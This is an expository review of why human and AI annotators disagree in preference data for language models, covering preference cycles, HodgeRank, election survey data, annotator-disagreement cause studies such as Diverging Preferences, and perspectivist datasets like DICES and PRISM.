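A general preference model can represent a cycle because it takes two responses together and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other, instead of giving each response a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by researchers at Google DeepMind, trains a language model on these estimates. Two copies of the model compete to give the response people would prefer, and the ideal result is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In the town example, that strategy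 is to recommend each option a third of the time.

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, if there are no ties and training reaches the ideal solution, the model gives varied answers if and only if no single response beats every other by a majority. When such a winner exists, the model gives that response every time. In the gun example, the moderate response beats each of the others 51–49, so the model would always recommend moderate rules, although 98 percent of people have a different first choice. Nash learning therefore varies its answers when preferences form a cycle at the top, which is not the same as the question being contested. If the cycle came from annotators guessing, the model would vary its answers for no good reason.

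### Separating a ranking from a cyclic remainder

Checking for cycles gives a yes or no answer, which one changed vote can reverse. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method, now known as HodgeRank, that measures how far a set of comparisons departs from a consistent ranking. It splits the margins between responses into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic remainder.

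Suppose five annotators vote on each pair of A, B and C. A beats B by 4–1, B beats C by 3–2 and A beats C by 3–2, so the margins are 3, 1 and 1. If the margins came from a set of scores, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, which is 4. The actual lead is 1, which is 3 less. With equal numbers of votes on all pairs, the best fit spreads this discrepancy evenly, 1 to each pair.

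| Comparison | Margin | Consistent part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of squares | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The consistent part puts A two points ahead of B and C, which tie. The cyclic part runs from A to B to C and back to A, with the same strength on each step. It accounts for 3/11 of the squared total, or 27 percent, although the majorities form no cycle. In the town example, the cyclic part accounts for the whole squared total. For larger sets of responses, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part into inconsistencies within groups of three and those that appear only around longer loops. If most are within groups of three, the broad ranking may be sound even when the order of neighbouring items is unreliable. They imagine diners who have no agreed order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar,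 foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group.

The size of the cyclic part has two weaknesses as a flag. First, it depends on how the developer measures margins. If all five annotators rank the responses A, B, C, every margin is 5, but a consistent set of scores would need A to beat C by 10. HodgeRank then assigns a ninth of the squared total to the cyclic part, even though the annotators agree completely. Other scales avoid this, and Jiang and colleagues allow for several. Second, two equal camps with opposite rankings produce a margin of zero on every pair, so there is no cyclic part to detect.

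Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles may be inherent in the data and need not come from errors. Their method measures the amount of inconsistency, but a developer needs other evidence to identify its cause.

### Cycles in elections

Election data can be used to test how often preference cycles occur in large groups with real political differences. Barbaro and Kurella analysed surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. About 424,000 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treated equal ratings as indifference, and worked out who would win every two-way contest.

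The researchers found no election-wide cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. To check the result, they drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. About 74 percent of the Peruvian samples had no cycle. When they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented voters, the cycle disappeared from the original result and from every new sample. They conclude that no election in the data shows a robust cycle.

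Cycles were almost as rare among parties that had lost to the overall winner. Across all elections, voters' preferences formed cycles in only 5 of 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, or 0.06 percent. If every ranking had been equally common, about 700 groups would have had cycles.

Votes between pairs of parties can be close and still produce a consistent order, as in the Dutch election of 2017. Respondents preferred the conservative VVD to the green GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and the more centrist D66 to the VVD by 342 to 327. The most direct way to get a cycle would have required more people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, but only about 5 percent of respondents held that ranking. Around 80 percent had single-peaked preferences over the three parties.

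In 83 percent of elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions, rather than one, to describe voters' ratings. Perfect single-peakedness is also unrealistic in a large survey, because almost every possible ranking has some supporters. Barbaro and Kurella argue that approximate order is enough, because voters seldom rank the middle party last. They also found that people liked a party less the further from themselves they placed it on a left–right scale.

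A 2014 review had concluded that the practical importance of Condorcet's paradox was still unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella attribute this largely to a lack of reliable data, and count only two national elections in the literature that probably had a cycle: Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. The new study covers far more elections, but it depends on like–dislike ratings being a fair guide to how people would choose between two parties. It also places unrated parties at the bottom of each respondent's ranking, though replacing the missing ratings with each party's median rating did not substantially change how often cycles occurred.

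These findings make cycles a poor way to identify contested political prompts. If three responses to a prompt take the positions of three parties, the public may be closely divided even though its preferences have almost no chance of forming a cycle. The election data offer less guidance about prompts where responses differ on several qualities at once, such as a request for a wedding speech.

### Cycles in one person's choices

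So far, each annotator has had one stable ranking, but people sometimes seem to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that much of the evidence for such cycles comes from mistaking changing preferences for contradictory ones. They give the example of a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week and, when offered two places, always chooses the one nearer to that day's classroom. There are three classrooms, and each produces a different ranking of the places. As a result, two-thirds of the time the adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, which is a Condorcet cycle within one person.

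The researchers use a test that allows for this. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, then for any three options P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) can't exceed 1. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. A second adviser chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent and A over C 70 percent. These choices contain no cycle, but the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them.

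The same limit applies to annotators with consistent rankings. In a cycle of three options, the three majorities can add up to at most 200 percent, so they cannot all exceed two-thirds. If a large sample shows a cycle with 80 percent majorities on all three pairs, a clash between fixed rankings cannot fully explain it. Annotators may, for instance, be judging each pair by a different standard.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied suitable tests to past experiments and found few clear violations. Among 107 sets of choices pooled across people, four departed significantly from the limit, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5 percent level. They then had 18 people choose between gambles, 20 times for each pair. One person violated the limit significantly, in two of the three sets of gambles.

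The experiment also showed that simply counting cycles is misleading. People who often change their minds can produce many cycles without ever holding a contradictory preference. The researchers grouped each person's answers into 20 rounds and counted the cycles. The two sets of answers that significantly violated the limit contained 29 and 46 cycles. Another 12 sets contained more than 29 cycles without violating it significantly, and six of those fitted consistent rankings perfectly.

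### Cycles in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators to compare responses. These AI judges also produce cycles, which researchers explain in different ways.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat preference cycles as random error. They had several model judges compare four responses to each prompt and found cycles on 5 to 9 percent of prompts. Their method keeps the comparisons that fit an overall ranking and discards the rest. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a model trained this way scored 52.9, compared with 51.6 for one trained on the judges' plain win rates. The gain is modest, and each score varied by about one point between training runs.

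The proof that cycles expose errors assumes that every prompt has one true ranking and that each judgment departs from it at random. The method's success is some evidence that the discarded comparisons were unhelpful for training, but it can't show that cycles in human votes are errors. In the town example, the same procedure would remove one of three equally legitimate majorities. The share of prompts with cycles also varied with the wording of the judge's instructions, from 2.3 to 6.7 percent across four versions given to one judge. *Voting with the Graph* attributes this to some versions producing more ties, which leave fewer comparisons that could form a cycle.

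Another explanation is that the judge is balancing several criteria. Suppose three responses rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on warmth. A judge who chooses whichever response is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle with criteria in place of voters. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) name this as a common source of cycles, along with inconsistent judgments on a single criterion. They report that asking AI judges about each criterion separately reduces cycles but does not eliminate them.

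Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that one model can contain several consistent rankings and draw on a different one each time. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare pairs from sets of 50 items, varying the wording and the order of the two options. If a model had only one ranking and made random errors, and it usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than random errors could explain, even with the wording and order fixed. Assuming several rankings often predicted unseen choices better than assuming one, though the researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce a similar pattern.

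### Factual and value-laden comparisons

Chawla and colleagues' tasks allow a direct comparison between kinds of question. Two tasks had correct answers: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The others asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The table shows how far six of the models broke the rule beyond what a single ranking with random errors would predict, in percentage points averaged over groups of three items.

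| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Moral dilemmas produced the most inconsistency in five of the six models, which gives some support to using inconsistency to flag contested questions. But half-lives produced more inconsistency than jokes did in five of the six, and for Qwen 2.5 they produced more than moral dilemmas did. A threshold low enough to flag jokes would therefore also flag a hard factual task in most of these models.

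Finding several rankings doesn't solve the problem either. For Qwen 2.5, the method found the equivalent of 2.8 equally common rankings on the moral dilemmas and 4.5 on half-lives. Chawla and colleagues interpret the moral rankings as different values and the factual ones as persistent confusion. DeepSeek-R1, for example, put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. This interpretation is sensible but relies on knowing beforehand that city populations have a correct answer.

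Chawla and colleagues also applied their method to human votes on the moral dilemmas. The largest group, 59 percent of the votes, tended to protect children and pregnant women. Another 26 percent fitted a ranking that protected law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The study has no matching human votes on the factual tasks. None of the studies described here measures whether human feedback contains more cycles on value-laden prompts than on factual ones.

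Most existing preference datasets are poorly suited to answering that question because they offer only two responses per prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences over answers to 300,000 questions, with two answers in each record. Some questions appear in several records, so in principle a researcher could join the pairs and look for cycles. But nearly all the records come from a collection that infers preferences mainly from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Preferences inferred from scores cannot form a cycle, however much the voters disagreed, because if one comment outscores a second and the second outscores a third, the first must also outscore the third.

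## Causes of disagreement found by reading the cases

Vote counts can't show why annotators disagreed, so several research teams have read the disputed items. In *Diverging Preferences*, the main such study of preference data, Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Most disputes seemed to come from unclear requests or from the length or format of the responses. Disputes over refusals, which come closest to disputes over values, were common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2.

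### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each compared by four annotators. Each annotator either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. The annotators came from a pool of 189 fluent English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Most prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, but some came from a collection that Anthropic built to train models to be harmless.

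In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the helpfulness of each response separately on a five-point scale, instead of choosing between responses. Three people scored each response, and two more did so if the first three scores were more than two points apart. To turn these scores into preferences, Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between an annotator's scores for two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as a strong one.

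The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out many of the pairs needed for a flag. Wang and colleagues removed about 10 percent of the samples for high disagreement, using much the same rule as for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Zhang and colleagues restored the missing pairs and individual scores, which gave them about 12,000 pairs.

A pair of responses counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one had a strong preference. A 3–1 vote therefore counts if any of the four preferences is strong, but a 2–2 vote doesn't count if all four are slight. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators on both sides had strong preferences in only 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

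Random mistakes alone could produce similar rates of disagreement. If everyone favoured the same response but each annotator picked the wrong one 12 percent of the time, four annotators would disagree on 40 percent of pairs and three on 32 percent. This rough comparison ignores ties and the requirement for a strong preference, but it suggests HelpSteer2's lower figure may partly come from having fewer annotators per pair.

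### Ten causes in four classes

Zhang and colleagues developed their list of causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often they found each cause among diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
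| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Many of these disagreements are about how to present an answer. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another asked how two Chinese cities' hot pots differ, and the two responses were organised differently. Readers could reasonably prefer either response in both cases, but neither question is contested in the way the death penalty is.

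The percentages add up to 161 for MultiPref and 162 for HelpSteer2 because one pair can have several causes, with an average of about 1.6. For example, a long response may also use more headings and assume more knowledge. Adding the four style figures together therefore would not give the share of disputes about style.

The percentages are also probably based on only the 100 pairs that Zhang and colleagues read from each dataset, though they do not state which pairs they used. With a sample that size, the 38 percent figure for length has a margin of error of about 10 points, and a cause found in none of the pairs could still have a true share of up to about 3 percent.

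To check the categories, three of the researchers independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. When two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is high enough to show that length is a more common cause than complexity, but the cause of any single dispute is still quite uncertain.

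### The same flag on different prompts

The share of flagged pairs that involve a refusal dispute would depend heavily on the dataset. In MultiPref, the share among diverging pairs is at least 25 percent, because "one response refuses" and "both responses refuse" can't apply to the same pair. It could be as high as 45 percent if the four refusal causes never overlap. The same reasoning gives 4 to 8 percent for HelpSteer2.

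If the percentages hold across each dataset, a developer who flags every diverging pair would flag about 3,900 pairs in MultiPref, of which between 980 and 1,760 would involve refusals. In HelpSteer2, the developer would flag about 2,900 pairs, of which at most 230 would involve refusals and about 690 would involve errors in a response. In one HelpSteer2 pair with an error, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group, and a response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

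The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. More than 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, where refusals are much more likely. A developer could therefore raise or lower the share of value-laden prompts among flagged pairs by collecting different prompts, without changing the flag.

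The rating forms may also have contributed. HelpSteer2 annotators gave each response a separate pass or fail for safety, so someone who objected to an answer on safety grounds could record that without lowering its helpfulness score. In MultiPref, an annotator's overall choice between two responses could reflect both helpfulness and safety. Zhang and colleagues did not run both rating methods on the same prompts, so we can't tell from their figures how much each difference matters.

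### Refusals as a stand-in for values

Annotators can disagree about a refusal because their values differ. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other suggested methods. An annotator's choice could depend on their views about animals or about how far an assistant should go along with a request it considers harmful.

Other refusal disputes have little to do with values. One user typed a scrambled version of "three times nine minus seven", which has a correct answer, 20. One response said the expression could not be evaluated, while the other tried to interpret it. When another user asked why Latinos are privileged, both responses challenged the premise, but one did so with an apology and a direct correction. Annotators may have disagreed about tone while agreeing about the question. Disputes between two refusals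 like these make up the largest refusal category in MultiPref.

Counting refusals also misses value disputes in which both responses answer the question. If two responses about abortion lean in opposite directions and one is much longer, a coder might record only the difference in length, because the list has no category for moral or political disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built the list from what they read, so they would probably have added such a category if these disputes had been common. But they could easily have missed a cause that appeared in only one or two pairs out of 100.

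### Earlier studies of inference and offensive language

Researchers had already used this method on other language tasks. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They coded 450 items that each had votes from 100 people, plus 60 on which five annotators had not reached a majority. They identified ten causes of disagreement, none of which concerned values, and grouped them into three classes: uncertain meaning, incomplete instructions and annotators' habits.

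Even so, some votes were split almost evenly. One text described a park in India that was named after Corbett after independence. Annotators decided whether it followed that "The park used to be named after Corbett". Of the 100 annotators, 36 said it followed, 30 saw a contradiction and 34 chose neither. "Used to" suggests that the name has since changed, and it's unclear which period the sentence refers to. A flag for split votes would mark this item even with 100 annotators, although the disagreement is entirely about language.

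Jiang and de Marneffe also distinguish two sources of disagreement on this task. In the first, annotators read the sentences the same way but are unsure what is true. For example, a man nods after someone calls something absurd, and annotators must judge whether he agrees. In the second, annotators read the sentences differently, and each is sure of their answer. To tell these cases apart, Jiang and de Marneffe suggest asking annotators to select several labels, use a sliding scale or explain their choice.

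Values play a larger role in disagreements about offensive language. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, coded 2,574 tweets about covid-19, US elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowd workers had judged whether each tweet was offensive, and at least one had disagreed with the rest. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into 13 types under four classes. A second linguist also coded 200 of the tweets, and agreement between the two coders had a kappa of 0.59. About 40 percent of tweets had more than one cause, but the table counts only the one the coder considered most likely.

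| Main cause | Tweets with a 3–2 vote | Tweets with a 4–1 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66% | 67% |
| Ambiguity | 20% | 19% |
| Missing information | 14% | 13% |
| Careless annotation | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Subjectivity was the main cause of two-thirds of the disputes. This category includes disagreements about political and moral values, but also about whether a swear word is offensive when it isn't aimed at anyone, as in a tweet that used one to describe a second wave of covid-19. The ambiguous tweets included sarcasm and a joke that George Floyd had cured covid-19.

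The causes were almost the same for 3–2 and 4–1 votes. If close splits were a better sign of differing values than lone dissents, subjectivity should have been more common among the 3–2 votes. Sandri and colleagues did not code any unanimous tweets, so their results can't show whether subjective tweets are more likely than others to cause disagreement.

*From Dissonance to Insights*, a 2023 study of legal cases, compared several lists of causes of disagreement and observed that their broad classes overlap, while the detailed causes depend on the task. Xu and Jurgens also group causes under the data, the task and the annotators, but stress that the three interact. For example, people from different backgrounds may read an ambiguous sentence differently. Ambiguity and background then both contribute to the disagreement, and a coder who has to choose one records only part of the explanation.

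### What coding agreed items would show

Finding a plausible cause in a disputed item doesn't prove that it caused the dispute. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length and format. If Zhang and colleagues had also coded pairs on which annotators agreed, they might have found notable differences in length in 38 percent of those too. A developer then couldn't use length to predict which pairs will divide annotators.

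The inference study's 450-item sample included some items with high agreement, which allows a partial check of whether these causes produce disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label for 18 percent of the items where the potential cause was the meaning of a word, and for 25 percent of those where it was timing. The coders found no cause for 11 items, and an average of 84 annotators agreed on those. The causes therefore seem related to disagreement, but they don't reliably produce it.

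*Diverging Preferences* also has no category for annotators' mistakes. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may miss or consider minor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but their scheme could not have recorded a careless vote. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a coder would still see one long response and one short one, and could reasonably attribute the disagreement to length.

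Sandri and colleagues included careless annotation as a cause, but only for tweets with a clearly wrong label. They found just 12 cases and attribute the low number to strict quality control in the original dataset. The true number is probably higher. If each worker made a mistake 5 percent of the time, a tweet on which all five actually agreed would still have about a 20 percent chance of a 4–1 vote. A coder would notice such a mistake on a harmless tweet about art but would take it for a political difference on a tweet about Donald Trump.

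*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of how physicians judged AI answers to medical questions, provides a better test because it compares cases with and without a suspected cause of disagreement. When physicians had agreed that a case lacked information someone could have supplied, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When they had agreed that the medicine itself was ambiguous, the odds were almost unchanged (1.01 times). But missing information explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement, and normative language also explained little.

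That result is discouraging for a flag, because informed people might be expected to differ on genuinely ambiguous medical cases. But medical uncertainty isn't the same as a conflict of values, and physicians may share professional standards that the general public lacks. The study also shows that a cause can look convincing in individual cases and still have no measurable effect.

### Disagreement that changes with the question format

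Coding assumes that a reader can find the cause of a dispute in the item. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the same items divide people when the task changes. They recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness sets. Two students judged each item twice, once by scoring the two responses separately from 1 to 5, and once by choosing the better response and indicating whether it was a little or much better.

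The researchers called an item ambiguous if the students' answers were at least three points apart. On the preference scale, this means the students chose opposite responses and at least one of them had a strong preference, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' definition of divergence. About 10 percent of the separate ratings and 13 percent of the comparisons met the threshold, but these were mostly different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Unrelated sets of these sizes would have scored about 0.1 to 0.15.

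Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. When they converted each student's separate scores into a preference, it matched that student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. This doesn't fully establish their conclusion, because the students never repeated a task in the same format, and some of the mismatch could come from ordinary inconsistency. Either explanation is a problem for a flag based on so few votes, since most prompts marked as divisive in one format would not be flagged in the other.

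### Reasons that annotators never gave

All three of the main coding studies rely on coders' guesses about what annotators were thinking, which Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge is hard to know for certain. The guesswork matters most for disagreements about values. Sandri and colleagues didn't know who the annotators were, so they inferred "personal bias" partly from the topic, reasoning that people are likely to be biased about politics or covid-19. That inference may often be right, but it can't be used to show that disagreement identifies divisive topics, because the coders used the topic to explain the disagreement.

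*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reduced the guesswork by having annotators classify their own disagreements. The categories were an error, several correct answers, an earlier disagreement that had affected later answers, and everything else. This removes some false disputes that a vote count would include, but the last category could contain both value conflicts and unexplained mistakes. *ToxiREX* also found that understanding one disagreement often required looking at the others on the same comment.

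Annotators' own explanations may be unreliable too. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may make up a reason afterwards. They instead infer each annotator's standards from their labels across many texts. They first identify which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model for each annotator that shows which concepts make that person more likely to label a text unsafe. In tests with language models as annotators, the fitted models predicted the labels with more than 80 percent accuracy.

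A consistent pattern in one person's labels may not come from their values. An annotator who labels every exchange about weapons unsafe, even when the model refuses to help, may have strict views about weapons, or may have judged the user's request despite instructions to judge only the response. Oesterling and colleagues note that unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate. If a policy asks models to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", annotators may disagree because the phrase is vague, but nobody can make it precise without deciding whose idea of brotherhood to use.

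## Datasets that keep every annotator's label

Coders have to guess why annotators disagreed about a label partly because most datasets contain no information about those annotators. Perspectivist datasets store every judgment separately, with a code for the person who made it. Many also record each annotator's age, gender, ethnicity or politics, and a few record moral views. Researchers can then check whether people who disagree about one item also disagree about others, and whether the two sides differ in background.

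Datasets that keep every annotator's label are now common enough that *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses 16 families of them. Studies of these datasets show that individual annotators label consistently, but age, gender and similar traits predict little about how a particular person will label a particular text.

### DICES and PRISM

Lora Aroyo, who had argued alongside Welty that disagreement carries information, later led a project that collected far more votes per item than most. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains people's judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. The people who wrote the user's side had tried to provoke unsafe replies. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 annotators for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same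 label, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. A second part covers 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 annotators from India and the United States.

With 104 votes, a developer can estimate to within about 10 percentage points how a similar population would split. But Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't reliably separate sincere differences of belief from annotators' errors, poor task design and low-quality items.

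The method for calculating the overall label also adds some noise. Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. An annotator who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2 percent of the time would mark a completely safe conversation as unsafe about 28 percent of the time. In the real data, 33 percent of overall judgments were "unsafe". The dataset includes the separate answers, so a researcher could compare disagreement about misinformation with disagreement about politics, but the paper reports only the overall label.

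Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30 percent of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Random error is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result with this many votes. The experts, who also write the company's rating guidelines, probably applied a stricter standard. A clear majority among ordinary annotators therefore doesn't mean that experts would agree.

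PRISM has many more annotators, but far fewer of them label each item. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations, though not everyone did, and the dataset contains 8,011 in total. Two of the six could be about anything, two were meant to reflect the person's values, and two were meant to cover something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

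This design marks prompts as controversial without looking at votes, as a test of a flag requires, but PRISM can't provide the votes. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rated the same item. Agreement on an item is therefore mostly undefined, and so is a split majority. One person's slider scores also can't form a cycle. A researcher could compare different people's conversations about abortion, but their prompts and the models' responses would differ as well.

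PRISM is better suited to studying what individuals want. In its survey, participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study models fine-tuned for individual users. This research depends more on a detailed record of each person than on many votes on each response.

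For *That is Unacceptable* (2025), 57 annotators (30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers) judged YouTube comments about celebrities whom the public had tried to "cancel". Each comment has about six labels on average. The dataset also records the annotators' moral profiles, which reflect their values more directly than age or gender does. However, the annotators were chosen for their interest in the subject, so their disagreements may not match those of the wider public.

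### Whether labels follow demographics

Groups of annotators often differ on average. In *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset about the social dimensions people perceive in online text, men assigned more labels per example than women and favoured different ones. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, annotators' political ideology was linked to whether they labelled a post as speculation, with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Because the label is yes-or-no, this means ideology explained about 7 percent of the variance (0.27 squared). Education had a weaker link, with values of 0.07 to 0.13 for the labels where it mattered.

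The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a difference between group averages holds for individual members, when it may be a poor guide to any one of them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual labels, using about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, which learned from that person's labels. They then added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators between groups at random. Real groups predicted labels no better than shuffled ones. For example, all three versions of the model scored between 62.2 and 62.5 on women's labels, measured by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

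Demographics might still help when nothing else is known about a person, since the earlier model had already trained on an average of about 17 labels from each annotator. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on new annotators in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including the safety judgments from DICES, and varied the information it received about who was labelling each text.

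| Information given with the text | Prediction for annotators seen in training | Prediction for new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and education | Somewhat better than text alone | Almost no better than text alone |
| Annotator's code number | Much better than text alone | Almost no better than text alone |
| Both | About the same as the code number alone | Almost no better than text alone |

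Demographic profiles barely improved predictions for annotators the model hadn't seen, where code numbers can't help. They should have helped more if people with similar profiles label alike. The researchers found that demographics had helped mainly with annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, because the profile then identified the person just as a code number would. The large gain from code numbers is evidence that people label in consistent ways, so weak demographic effects don't mean that disagreement is random. The consistency could come from moral views, a general tendency to be strict, or a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Models that infer groups from the labels are designed to use this consistency without relying on demographics.

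Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, explain one reason earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. Fifty labels from one person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's age group. Their statistical models therefore allow each annotator to be harsher or more lenient than average before looking for group effects. In two datasets, one of offensive comments and one of hate speech, no demographic trait then had a clear effect by itself, although an earlier study of the offensive comments had found effects of age and gender.

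The effect of one trait sometimes depended on another. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging over politics would hide both differences. In a third dataset, on toxic comments, the researchers randomly split the annotators in half, into two groups with similar demographics. Only one trait, how much someone valued protecting vulnerable people, had a clear effect of its own in both groups. Only about half of all the effects, including those of combined traits, appeared in both groups.

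In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether an annotator was fine with seeing a comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both answers are so close to a toxicity rating that they mostly restate the disagreement. The method also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so Maurer and colleagues may have missed some small but real demographic differences.

Other studies do find demographic patterns. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) maps annotators so that people who label alike are closer together. On hate speech, white and non-white annotators occupied partly separate regions of the map. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels, with demographics and everything else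 accounting for the other 8 percent. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator.

These last two figures are compatible because most tweets are not borderline. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises a 50 percent chance to 85 percent, but a 1 percent chance to only about 5 percent. Group differences can therefore be small across a whole dataset and still matter on the divided items a flag would select. Xu and Jurgens also stress that demographic effects depend on the task. They cite research in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics, whereas demographics did not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging whether two words are similar.

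### Experts and crowds

A developer can choose a type of annotator more easily than it can balance every demographic trait. The effect of that choice can be studied in the preference dataset MultiPref, where two ordinary crowd workers and two people screened for expertise judged each of 10,461 response pairs. Jha found that the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time.

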